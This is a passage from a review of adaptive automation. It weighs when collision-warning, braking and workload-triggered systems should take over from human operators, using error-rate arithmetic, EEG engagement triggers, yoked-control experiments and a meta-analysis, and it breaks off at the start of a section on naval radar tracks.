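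The chance of stepping in wrongly is the same whether the computer warns the driver or brakes. A false warning annoys the driver and may make them distrust the system, while false braking could cause a rear-end collision. The computer may also fail to notice that the driver is already braking. If it missed this 2 percent of the time, it would step in needlessly in 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9 percent of dangerous situations where the driver is already braking. The driver would hear a pointless warning or feel the car brake a little harder than expected. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this error to be rare, because a car can easily detect its own driver's braking.

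The probabilities also depend on timing. A computer that waits can collect more evidence and so raise fewer false alarms, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Jones's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the same trade-off for collision warnings and adds that frequent unnecessary alerts reduce trust in the system. Suppose waiting one second halves *f* to 0.005 but lowers *r* from 0.8 to 0.5, so that warnings would prevent only 47 percent of the accidents. Waiting then favours automatic braking over warnings, because braking would still prevent 93 percent if enough distance remained, with half as many false interventions.

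*To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes layered assistance, in which the car warns first and takes control only if the driver doesn't respond or too little time is left. In the example, this would keep the 93 percent prevention rate while leaving four out of five of those stops to the driver, as long as the warning came early enough for the driver to respond and for the car to take over if the driver didn't.

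The response rate of 0.8 is an average, and the rate can vary widely with the operator's state. Suppose 70 percent of the drivers who fail to brake are distracted and respond to 95 percent of warnings, while the other 30 percent are drowsy and respond to 45 percent. The average is still 0.8, but warnings would prevent only 42 percent of the drowsy drivers' accidents. Designers who measure the response rate with alert volunteers will overestimate how much a warning helps the people most likely to need it.

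### Blocking a lane change

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other example, a driver is about to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. Here the computer first looks for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then judges whether the lane is safe.

The computer can warn the driver or intervene in one of two ways. "Soft protection" makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer but still lets the driver turn it, while "hard protection" ignores the driver's steering for a while. Suppose the computer detects 90 percent of intended lane changes and 95 percent of dangers, and that drivers abandon the lane change after 80 percent of warnings and 90 percent of soft interventions.

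| Response | Chance of preventing the accident | Effect if the lane is in fact safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684 | The driver hears a needless warning |
| Soft protection | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.770 | The driver has to push harder |
| Hard protection | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | The driver can't change lanes |

At the same false-danger rate of 0.01, the computer would wrongly oppose 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9 percent of safe lane changes, whichever response it used. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily reduce this figure. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and drivers differ in skill and in what they consider risky, so no single threshold will suit them all.

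Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but drivers didn't fully accept it when Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator in 2007 and 2008. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection against lane changes, even though it kept them safer when they disregarded warnings. They had these reservations about a computer that never made a mistake, and the experiments can't show how they would react to one that sometimes blocked a safe manoeuvre.

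The equations also leave out dangers in the driver's own lane. If a driver tried to swerve around a pedestrian, hard protection could block the swerve because of a faster car in the next lane and keep the car heading for the pedestrian. The analysis would count that as an accident prevented. Soft protection at least lets the driver overrule the computer.

### Errors with a common cause

All these results assume that the computer's judgements of the road and the driver fail independently. But low sun might blind both the camera facing the road and the one facing the driver, or a processor fault might affect both judgements. Some results depend on this assumption much more than others.

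Whether the errors in the two judgements are independent hardly matters in the braking example. The computer recognises 95 percent of dangers and 98 percent of cases of inaction. Both judgements are therefore right in at least 93 percent of cases, if the errors never coincide, and at most 95 percent, if they overlap as much as possible. Assuming independence gives 93.1 percent. The chance of braking wrongly in a safe situation can't exceed 1 percent, because the computer must first detect a danger that isn't there.

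Independence matters more when two errors must coincide to cause an intervention. Suppose a driver is staying in lane and the next lane is clear. The computer would intervene only if it wrongly detected both an intended lane change and a danger. If these errors occur 5 percent and 1 percent of the time and are independent, they coincide 0.05 percent of the time. Inagaki and Sheridan call this kind of failure negligible, but only on the assumption that the errors are independent. If one cause produced both errors, the probability could reach 1 percent, 20 times as high. For example, a bend in the road might make the driver check the mirror more often and also make the radar assign a following car to the wrong lane.

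When a rule requires two indicators to agree before automation starts, designers can't calculate its false-alarm rate by multiplying the two indicators' rates unless they have tested how often both are wrong at the same moment.

### Why most overload alarms may be false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong in most of its alarms if the state it looks for is rare. Suppose an air traffic controller is overloaded in 2 percent of minutes, and a workload detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Over 1,000 minutes, it would produce these results:

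| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not overloaded | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 15.5 percent, would be true. In eight hours of work, the controller would get about nine true alarms and 47 false ones. Raising the sensitivity to 0.99 would still leave 83 percent of alarms false, while raising the specificity to 0.99 would reduce that share to 35 percent. When overload is rare, designers gain more from reducing false alarms than from catching the few cases the system misses.

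Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same point about driving, where impending collisions are so rare that most alarms from even a sensitive system may be false. Farber and Paley (1993) estimated that, without warning systems, 173 of every million stops by a car ahead would end in a crash. At that rate, more than a third of a detector's alarms would be false even if it caught 99.99 percent of impending crashes and gave a false alarm in only 0.01 percent of other stops. Computer security has the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation in which only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

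A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the machine makes a judgement. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested a system that warns drivers of hidden hazards. With a limit of 1 percent false positives per time window, the system gave 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. This estimate is rough because it comes from only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings. A workload detector that judged every second would have 60 times as many chances of a false alarm as one that judged every minute.

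Designers could require two alarms in consecutive minutes. As with two separate indicators, this would lower the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent only if the errors were independent. A controller whose heart rate is high because of a fever will probably trigger the detector in both minutes.

Another option is to use the detector only when overload is more likely. If controllers are overloaded in 10 percent of minutes at peak hour and 0.5 percent at night, half of the peak-hour alarms will be true, compared with only 4 percent of the night alarms. This supports combining a bodily or performance indicator with a traffic count, provided that the detector is equally accurate at both times. Designers would have to check that, since controllers also move and talk more when they are busy.

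### The probability at which acting is worthwhile

An alarm that is usually false can still justify help if the help does much good when needed and little harm when not. Let *p* be the probability that the controller really is overloaded, *B* the benefit of helping an overloaded controller, and *C* the cost of imposing the same help on one who is coping. Both are measured against doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when

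*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If the benefit of acting during overload is nine times the harm of acting when there is none, the machine should act whenever the probability of overload exceeds 10 percent. If the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which computer security alerts to escalate, with the harm from a missed attack in place of the benefit.

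Different kinds of help need different limits, even with the same detector. Here are three from the controller's sector, with illustrative costs and benefits in arbitrary units:

| Help | Cost if wrong | Benefit if right | Act above | Worthwhile at 15.5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the flights due for transfer | 1 | 20 | 5 percent | Yes |
| Take over routine transfers | 5 | 30 | 14 percent | Barely |
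| Issue instructions to separate aircraft | 200 | 100 | 67 percent | No |

An authorisation condition could therefore give the automation more authority as the probability of overload rises. This works only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the controller is overloaded in about 30 percent of the minutes to which the detector assigns a 30 percent probability.

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces this type of rule to C. K. Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on when a classifier should decline to decide. It treats the threshold as an economic quantity and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change. For example, a needless takeover might do more harm during a radar failure, because handling each transfer personally then helps the controller keep track of the traffic.

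The same reasoning can settle the choice between warning and braking. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, use expected value to compare a human with a machine at detecting failures. Their method needs the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the harms of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. In the braking example, the share of accidents prevented is 18.6 percentage points higher with automatic braking than with warnings, but automatic braking brakes wrongly in 0.98 percent of safe situations. Suppose 173 in a million situations are dangerous with an inactive driver, and the rest are safe. Automatic braking then does better than warnings if the harm of an accident is more than about 300 times the extra harm of a false braking compared with a false warning.

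Robotics research shows how demanding this test can be. For Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, the question was whether alarms that predict a robot's failure are worth acting on. They saved simulated robots' states during a task and restarted them from the same points with different responses. One response was to stop the robot and start again. If *q* is the share of attempts that fail, acting on alarms pays only while the false-alarm rate stays below

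*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) × average saving per failed attempt ÷ cost of a false alarm.

Stopping an attempt that would fail saves only the rest of its running time, while a false alarm ends one that would have succeeded and makes the robot repeat it. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth acting on only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful attempts. Conventional measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on their alarms was better than never intervening.

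The value of an alarm also depended on the help available. In one condition, the robot failed 66 times. Only 14 of those attempts included a point from which it still had a good chance of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery. In other conditions, the recovery script made success less likely. In adaptive automation, the value of a workload detector therefore depends on the help it triggers.

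### Simulating the operator

A designer can also test different thresholds on a simulated operator before building anything. Rusnock (2013) did this in the dissertation *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation*. The simulated operator had the same two tasks as the people in the ground-vehicle study described earlier, which were to report when icons on a map appeared, disappeared or moved, and to spot armed enemies in a video feed.

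Rusnock used discrete-event simulation, in which a program moves from one event to the next and updates the operator's situation each time. When an icon changes, the simulated operator either misses it or sees it and takes time to identify it and select a button. Rusnock based the error rates and many of the times on the first 30 participants in a 150-person experiment. Each step has published values for its demands on vision, hearing, thought and movement. Watching the map scores 6.0 for vision, while identifying a change scores 5.0 for vision and 6.8 for thought. The program adds up the values for everything the operator is doing at each moment. A later version adds a penalty when tasks compete for the same mental resources.

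Rusnock checked the model by comparing its predictions with measurements from the experiment in 12 conditions. Predicted workload correlated above 0.90 with Instantaneous Self-Assessment ratings, three NASA-TLX subscales and the inverse of heart rate variability. It matched the ratings better than most of the bodily measures did.

Rusnock averaged across all participants in each condition before calculating these correlations, so the correlations don't contradict the weak agreement across individuals that Matthews and colleagues found. They support using the model to predict which conditions the average person will find harder, but not to decide whether a particular operator is overloaded now. The check wasn't fully independent, because some of the participants had also supplied the model's task times.

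Averaging can also hide errors in the model's peaks. When Rusnock added the penalty for competing tasks, the model produced unrealistically high spikes in workload, so she had the simulated operator do tasks one at a time whenever workload would exceed 80. Despite these changes, the correlation with the Instantaneous Self-Assessment ratings only fell from 0.929 to 0.927. Because the correlation is so insensitive to such changes, it provides little evidence about momentary workload, which is what a trigger responds to.

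Rusnock then let automation take over the map task whenever predicted workload reached a set level, called the invoking threshold. She tried thresholds from 10 to 40, and most of the difference in workload came between 24 and 25. In the condition with the most threats, average workload was 20.6 without automation, 16.0 with a threshold of 10, 16.6 at 24, 18.8 at 25 and 19.2 at 40. The jump probably occurs because the model adds up a limited set of fixed scores, so many thresholds fall between the same two totals. Rusnock chose 24 but described it as specific to these tasks.

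She also compared two rules for switching the automation off. Both used a workload threshold of 24 for switching it on. One rule switched it off at a separate, usually lower threshold, a form of hysteresis. The other kept it on for a fixed period before checking whether workload had fallen below 24. She aimed to keep average workload between 1.5 and 7.5.

| Switch-off rule | Few threats | Many map changes | Many threats |
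|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 10.6 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| Off below 24 | 9.7 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| Off below 5 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| On for at least 1 second | 8.6 | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| On for at least 10 seconds | 5.1 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| On for at least 30 seconds | 3.4 | 5.9 | 10.5 |

Fixed periods reduced workload more, with most of the benefit reached by about 10 seconds. With many threats, however, no rule reached the target, because the automation took over the map while the extra work came from the video. O'Hara and Higgins blamed this kind of mismatch for some failures of adaptive automation.

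The table alone isn't enough to choose the best period, since leaving the automation on permanently would reduce predicted workload even further. Rusnock weighed workload against situation awareness, which she estimated from the share of changes the operator identified and the time spent watching the map. Both measures stayed higher with switch-off thresholds. They are crude, however, because automation that takes over the map almost inevitably lowers them, even if the operator understands the situation just as well.

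The model also assumes that the map task requires no effort once the automation takes it over, and that switching adds no workload. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, contradicts the second assumption. In three studies with 40 participants each, workload remained raised after switches between manual and automatic control. A model that omits this effect will overstate the benefit of short periods of help.

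*Assessing Cognitive Workload Prediction Models Using a Continuous Subjective Approach* (Rowan, 2024) checked another workload model minute by minute. Forty people spent 20 minutes on simplified cockpit tasks, and automation handled the tracking task for half the time. Every minute, they rated their workload as a percentage of their maximum. The average rating was 51 percent with manual tracking and 37 percent with automatic tracking. It was 39 percent when demands were low and 49 percent when they were high.

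Rowan considered the model valid because its predictions changed in the same directions as participants' ratings, but the sizes of the changes didn't match. On average across the four orders in which participants experienced the conditions, automatic tracking changed the model's predictions about four times as much as the difference between low and high demands did, but it changed participants' ratings only about 1.4 times as much. A designer who relied on the model would expect more relief from automatic tracking, relative to the effect of task demands, than people reported. The schedule also fixed the switches in advance, so the experiment didn't test a workload threshold.

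### Finding the error rates and costs

All of these calculations require error rates that must be measured separately, which takes many hours of observation when the state is rare. If a controller is overloaded in 2 percent of minutes, researchers need to observe about 83 hours of work to record 100 overloaded minutes. If the detector caught 90 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 83 and 94 percent. Harmful interventions can be rarer still. To be 95 percent confident that a car brakes wrongly in fewer than one in 10,000 safe situations, testers would need about 30,000 such situations with no false braking.

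Although a camera recording can show whether the car ahead braked, no recording directly shows whether a controller was overloaded. The workload detector's measured error rates therefore depend on how researchers label each minute, as with the classifiers described earlier.

The error rates may also change once the system is in use, because people adapt to it. Inagaki reports that Japanese regulators had automatic braking designed to reduce collision damage rather than prevent collisions, partly because they feared that drivers would stop watching the road. He doubted that drivers would do so with an emergency system, since they would rarely see it work and would gain only a few seconds of free attention. If the regulators were right, dangerous situations with an inactive driver would become more common, and an estimate of their frequency based on earlier traffic would be too low.

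Weighing harms and benefits takes judgement as well as measurement, and the people affected may disagree. Needless braking may harm the driver behind, who never chose the system. The people responsible can still decide when the machine should act without agreeing on an exact value for every outcome. The workload detector in the example raises 98 false alarms for every 18 true ones, so they only need to judge whether the benefit of one justified takeover outweighs the harm of about 5.4 needless ones.

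## Laboratory experiments with automatic triggers

Experiments can measure how much a takeover by automation helps when someone needs it and how much harm it does otherwise. Researchers use a measurement to switch automation on and off, then record participants' performance and the workload they report. Most have tested students on simplified cockpit or control tasks, with triggers based on either performance or physiological signals.

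An improvement under an automatic trigger doesn't prove that the trigger works, because people usually find a job easier when a machine does part of it, whenever the help comes. To show that timing matters, researchers have to give other people the same amount of help at moments unrelated to their state. Only some of the experiments included this comparison.

### Triggers based on performance

In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, Montgomery (2001) tested several performance triggers for NASA. Students did three tasks at once. The main one was to keep the water in two reservoirs between 25 and 75 units while the program drained random amounts. They also had to reset any of four gauges that rose above 75 and click a bar when it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauges.

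In the first experiment, 17 students tried five ways of switching. In one, they could switch whenever they liked by pressing a key. In the others, the computer took over the gauges when a reservoir left its safe range. Under a broader version of this rule, the computer also took over when gauge errors exceeded 10 percent, or when the student's clicks on the bar were more than one standard deviation slower than that student's own average four times in a row.

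The reset rate for gauge alarms was 95 percent when the computer applied the broader rule and students decided when to take the gauges back, compared with 86 percent when students controlled all the switching. No method improved control of the reservoirs, although relief from the gauges should have left more attention for them. Automatic switching also confused students about who was in charge. While the computer had the gauges, students pressed a gauge key by mistake in about 1 percent of screen updates when they controlled the switching, 6 percent when the computer started the automation, and 9 percent when it both started and ended it.

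The second experiment, with 18 students, compared a trigger based on an absolute cut-off with one based on a change in performance. Under the first rule, the computer took over as soon as performance crossed a limit. Under the second, it waited until performance had continued to decline beyond the limit for two updates. The second rule resembles the requirement in the controller example that the message count stay high for 30 seconds before help starts. When the computer waited, students scored more points on average (1,577 against 1,377) and spent fewer updates in automation (45 against 57).

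The scoring system accounts for much of that difference. Students earned 20 points for each gauge alarm they reset, but nothing for those the computer reset. Montgomery estimated that there were 0.42 alarms per update, so spending 12 fewer updates in automation was worth about 100 of the 200 extra points. Once Montgomery credited students with the computer's resets, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Waiting did have another benefit when students worked against a time limit. Making the main task harder then led to more emergency shutdowns of the reservoirs under the absolute cut-off, but not detectably more under the other rule.

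Montgomery also tried a version in which the computer only signalled that it was time to switch, and the student pressed the key. Students then used the automation for 39 updates instead of 63, and the reset rate fell from 95 to 90 percent. They no longer made more mistaken key presses than when the computer only started the automation. Asking for consent may therefore have reduced confusion, but students also got less help from the automation.

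Kaber and Riley (1999) used a secondary task as the trigger. Their participants controlled a changing process while monitoring a separate display, and the computer automated the control task according to how well they monitored the display. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues report in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* that performance improved on both tasks. Monitoring can be expected to improve whenever a machine takes over competing work, so the result is weak evidence that the trigger started automation at good moments.

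Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, repeats Mark Scerbo's 1996 objection that a system that waits for errors is "entirely reactive". This is a serious weakness if the first error could be a collision, but it matters less if the error is a late reset of a gauge, or if the machine uses errors as the trigger for returning work to the operator. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), the system briefly returned an automated engine-monitoring task to operators under a performance-based rule. These operators then detected more failures than those whose monitoring task stayed automated throughout.

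A later experiment provides better evidence for performance triggers. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022) describes how Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) switched on a target-recognition aid according to how well people noticed changes on a display. People noticed more changes and reported less workload with the aid than without it, and the benefit was greater when poor performance triggered the aid than when it was always on. The always-on group had at least as much help, so the amount of help can't explain the difference. However, regular breaks from the aid might have worked as well as breaks timed by performance.

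### The EEG engagement index

The best-known bodily trigger is an index that Pope, Bogart and Bartolome published in 1995 and that NASA-funded researchers used for years afterwards:

*engagement* = 20 × *beta* ÷ (*alpha* + *theta*)

Each term is the strength of the brain's electrical activity in one frequency band: theta from 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha from 8 to 13, and beta from 13 to 22. Beta waves tend to be stronger when people are alert, and the other two when they are relaxed or drowsy. Suppose beta makes up 20 percent of the total signal, alpha 30 percent and theta 20 percent. The index is then 20 × 20 ÷ (30 + 20) = 8. If the person concentrates harder and beta rises to 24 percent while alpha falls to 22 and theta to 18, the index rises to 12.

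In the system Bailey and colleagues describe, four electrodes on the top and back of the head supply the signal. Every two seconds, a computer recalculates the engagement index from the last 20 seconds of signal. The threshold is the person's average index during 20 minutes of practice. The computer takes over one task when the index rises above this threshold and hands it back when the index falls below it. Engineers call this negative feedback, because each switch is meant to push engagement back towards its usual level.

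This threshold is the person's average index, so an index that varies evenly around it will be above the threshold half of the time, even during easy work. The system therefore regulates engagement but does not detect overload. It is also slower than the two-second updates suggest, because ten seconds after a sudden change, half of the data in the calculation still comes from before it. Hard thinking tends to strengthen theta waves at the front of the head, which could lower the index when it should rise. Placing the electrodes further back reduces this problem but may not remove it.

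Early results were promising. In 1999, Freeman and colleagues found that people kept a moving circle on target more accurately under negative feedback than under positive feedback, which drives engagement to extremes. In 2000, Prinzel and colleagues found that tracking was about 15 percent better with the system than with no automation. Freeman's team had also reported in 1998 that a rule based on changes in the signal led to better tracking than a fixed cut-off.

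These comparisons are weak tests of the system. Positive feedback takes work away from people who are disengaged and gives it to those who are highly engaged, so outperforming it shows only that sensible timing is better than counterproductive timing. The group with no automation had no help at all. A 1997 experiment by Prinzel, Hadley, Freeman and Mikulka also suggested a limit on the method's usefulness. Switching tasks in this way improved performance when workload was very low or very high, but worsened it at levels in between.

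### The same help at different times

A fairer comparison uses a "yoked" control group. Each person in it is paired with someone whose own readings control the automation, and the automation makes the same switches at the same times for both. Only the partner gets help in response to their own state. Researchers can also use a random schedule with a similar amount of automation.

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, assigned 36 people to three groups, two of which were controls. In the first group, each person's own EEG switched a tracking task between manual and automatic. The second group's task followed the first group's switching schedules, and the third group's followed random ones. Everyone also listened for unusual tones, which gave the researchers a measure of spare capacity.

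People whose own EEG controlled the switching made smaller tracking errors and rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX than either of the other groups. Their brains also responded more strongly to the tones, as expected if tracking left them more spare attention. Because the yoked group had identical help, this is direct evidence that timing contributed to the benefit. The size of the benefit is uncertain, however, because each group had only about 12 people.

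Bailey and colleagues repeated the yoked comparison with a harder set of tasks and found no significant benefit. Students had to track a target, keep two fuel tanks at the right level, watch for failures in an automated system, and remember the readings on surrounding displays. The EEG index switched only the tracking task. In a second experiment, other students could automate tracking for ten seconds by pressing the space bar, and each also had a yoked partner. Each experiment had 40 students, and the researchers analysed data from 36 of them.

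| Average result | Own EEG switches | Partner's EEG switches | Own key press switches | Partner's key press switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Failures detected | 87 percent | 77 percent | 89 percent | 82 percent |
| Displays recalled | 68 percent | 61 percent | 64 percent | 71 percent |
| NASA-TLX score | 59 | 63 | 73 | 61 |

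None of the average differences between the EEG groups was significant, but a further analysis found that students whose questionnaire answers suggested a complacent attitude to automation remembered the displays better when their own EEG controlled the switching. In the key-press experiment, students who made the decisions had significantly larger fuel errors and higher workload ratings than partners who received the same automation without asking for it.

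That second comparison isolates the burden of asking for help, because both groups had the same amount of automation. But the burden may depend on the design. Each press turned on automation for only ten seconds, a duration the researchers based on the average length of automation in the EEG experiment. Most students kept tracking automated only about 7 percent of the time. A key that kept the automation on for five minutes would require far fewer decisions.

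The researchers also found that students who pressed the key more often had larger tracking errors and higher workload, and suggested that invoking automation had distracted them. Students who were already struggling could equally have pressed the key more often because they needed help.

When the team compared system control with user control directly, students whose EEG triggered the switching rated their workload 20 percent lower than students who controlled the automation themselves. This is weaker evidence than the yoked comparisons because the two groups came from separate experiments and differed in how often and how long they had help, as well as in who controlled it. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of performance.

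The findings of Prinzel and colleagues and of Bailey's team may conflict less than they seem to. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with 18 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly one standard deviation. The workload gap between Bailey's two EEG groups was less than a third of a standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit of that size. The tasks also differed, and switching the tracking task can do little for someone whose main difficulty is remembering the displays.

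In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007), Wilson and Russell used a classifier that combined several bodily signals to recognise high and low workload while people operated simulated uncrewed aircraft. They set for each operator the level of difficulty that would trigger help, and found that this help significantly improved performance. Zhou and Liao cite research in which workload-triggered aid led to better targeting than either manual work or aid given at random times, which agrees with the 2001 EEG result.

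People may need time to benefit from automation triggered by bodily signals. In a simulation with several uncrewed aircraft, researchers compared help triggered by the operator's bodily signals, help the operator turned on, and no help. In the first session, operators who turned on the help themselves did slightly better than the others. Performance with the bodily trigger improved over later sessions, which experiments that test each person only once would miss.

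### Help that doesn't fit the task

One experiment tested whether adaptive help has to match the demands of the task. Sixty students operated a simulated ground vehicle while watching a video for armed people and a map for changes. Half received an aid that sounded whenever the map changed, and the others received automation that steered the vehicle. Each student worked with their assigned help always on and with an adaptive version that turned it on and off as demand changed.

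The researchers expected the sound to help more, because the work was mostly visual and the steering was easy. Students with the sound identified more of the changes, but they also reported more effort and time pressure. The researchers measured workload by heart rate variability, which is usually higher when mental effort is lower. By this measure, the effect of adaptation on workload depended on the aid.

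| Aid | Schedule | Map changes identified | Heart rate variability compared with rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Always on | 60 percent | −2.1 |
| Sound | Adaptive | 50 percent | +3.3 |
| Steering | Always on | 43 percent | +17.5 |
| Steering | Adaptive | 41 percent | +11.2 |

By this measure, adaptation lowered workload for students with the sound aid and raised it for students with the steering aid. The researchers concluded that adapting an aid is worthwhile only when it supports the mental resources under strain. NASA-TLX ratings did not show this reversal, so two workload measures again gave different results. With either aid, adaptation led students to identify fewer map changes but spot more armed people.

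A simpler explanation for part of this result may be the amount of help students received. The adaptive steering aid was off for half of each session, so students had to drive during that time and very likely worked harder than when the vehicle steered itself throughout.

The experiment also provides little evidence about good timing, because the aid followed a fixed schedule instead of responding to measurements of the student. It switched three minutes after each change in demand, to allow for the time a real system would need to detect the new state. Demand changed every six minutes for most of the session, so the aid was on for exactly half of the demanding minutes and half of the easy ones. A random schedule would match demand equally well on average. With a one-minute delay, the aid would have been on for most of the demanding minutes. Designers who add a waiting period to keep automation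 from switching on and off too often therefore need to compare that wait with the length of the demanding periods.

### What the pooled evidence can add

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, used meta-analysis to combine the results of 35 studies of adaptive automation published since 2000. Combining studies can reveal effects that small experiments miss. The results are in standard deviations, which makes studies with different scales comparable. Positive numbers mean better results with adaptive automation.

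| Outcome | Average effect | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

An effect of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation would outperform about 64 percent of people without it. An experiment would need about 130 people in each group, roughly seven times as many as Bailey's team had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. If Johnson's estimate is right, most single experiments on this subject were too small to establish whether adaptive automation improves performance.

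Johnson also found that triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, while triggers based on performance produced the smallest and least consistent ones. People may resent a machine that steps in after a mistake they could have corrected themselves. Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with event-based triggers or user control.

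These figures warrant caution. Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, despite promising standard measures of that variation in the method section. Johnson also ranks the triggers without giving an estimate for each type. All three confidence intervals in the table are exactly 0.50 wide, which would be unusual if different sets of studies had measured the different outcomes.

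Johnson counted systems as adaptive whether the machine or the user started the change, and compared them with either fixed automation or fully manual work. An average effect across those comparisons could therefore come from the help itself, from breaks in the help, or from good timing. Pooling only the experiments with yoked or random schedules would isolate the effect of timing, but there may be too few for a precise estimate.

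A review for the US Army shows that few papers on adaptive automation test working systems. For *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) searched four databases for research from the previous decade and found 2,555 records. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 133 articles, most of them reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers that merely mentioned the possibility of monitoring operators. Only 13 of the 133 applied adaptive automation in aviation.

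Even some of those 13 didn't test a trigger. One studied a holographic checklist for pilots flying alone, and another examined how often automation should fail in a simulated lunar landing for people to become good at noticing failures. Vogl and colleagues drew 40 recommendations from the articles and used their own judgement to condense them into ten. The first is that automation should adjust the division of tasks according to the operator's workload, fatigue and awareness. They don't say what level of any of these should cause a change, so their review would help a designer no more than the FAA's guidelines would.

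### From students to professionals

Students are suitable participants for testing whether a mechanism can work. If the timing of help makes no difference even on a simple task in a quiet room, designers have less reason to expect it to matter in a control room. Researchers can assign students to groups at random, repeat the same conditions and let the automation make mistakes without endangering anyone, which gave the yoked experiments the control they needed.

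The thresholds that trigger the automation are much less likely to carry over. Montgomery's limits of 25 and 75 units were set for an invented water system, and the EEG threshold was each student's average on a set of computer tasks. A designer could borrow the procedure, such as setting the limit at one standard deviation above a person's usual reaction time, but would have to recalculate the value for each operator and job. Even the procedure may fail with professionals, because they have learned to postpone minor tasks when they are busy, and a slow response could be a sign of good judgement.

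Selection made the laboratory groups even less typical. Montgomery admitted only students who reached a set standard in a preliminary test, and Bailey's team excluded four people from each experiment because they couldn't perform the tasks adequately. Sessions were also short. Montgomery's monitoring periods lasted less than ten minutes, which was probably too short for boredom to reduce attention. That may be why returning work to underloaded students brought no clear benefit. An air traffic controller may work for an hour or more at a time, and mistakes have far more serious consequences than lost points.

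Laboratory tasks also make overload more common than it is in real work. In the ground-vehicle experiment, demand was high for half of each session. Under those conditions, 90 percent of the alarms from the workload detector in the earlier example would be correct, compared with 15.5 percent when the detector monitors the rarely overloaded controller. A trigger can therefore have a clear benefit in an experiment even if most of its interruptions in real work would be unnecessary.

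Testing real workers doesn't solve these problems unless the system also acts on their readings. Zhou and Liao recorded EEG from 70 construction workers who were judging whether photographs of building sites showed hazards. The researchers trained a program to distinguish workers with high, medium and low accuracy only after the recordings, so no worker received help, and the study can't show whether help would have arrived at a useful moment.

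Most of these experiments also tested only one setting of each trigger, and Montgomery's two rules used the same limits. They can therefore show that one trigger did better than another, or better than a random schedule, but not that a slightly higher or lower threshold would have been worse. To justify the limit of four unanswered messages in the controller example, researchers would have to test limits of three, four and five with working controllers in realistic traffic. For each limit, they would need a comparison group that received the same amount of help at times unrelated to how busy the controllers were. They couldn't copy a colleague's schedule from the same traffic, because both controllers would be busy at the same moments and the copied help would arrive when it was needed.

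## Simulator trials with naval officers and air traffic controllers

Simulator trials test triggers on people who do the job or are about to qualify for it, using realistic displays and traffic. Such people are hard to recruit, so the main trials in naval command and air traffic control had only 4 to 14 participants each. The naval researchers counted objects on a radar display and tasks officers had left undone, while the air traffic teams measured controllers' brain activity.

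### Counting tracks instead of measuring workload

A warship's command team monitors every aircraft and vessel in the area. The ship's combat management system shows each one as a "track", a record of its position and what the team has worked out about it. For each track, an officer has to identify the type of craft, decide whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, judge the threat and, if necessary, direct weapons against it. The officer also has to keep watching identified tracks in case their behaviour changes.

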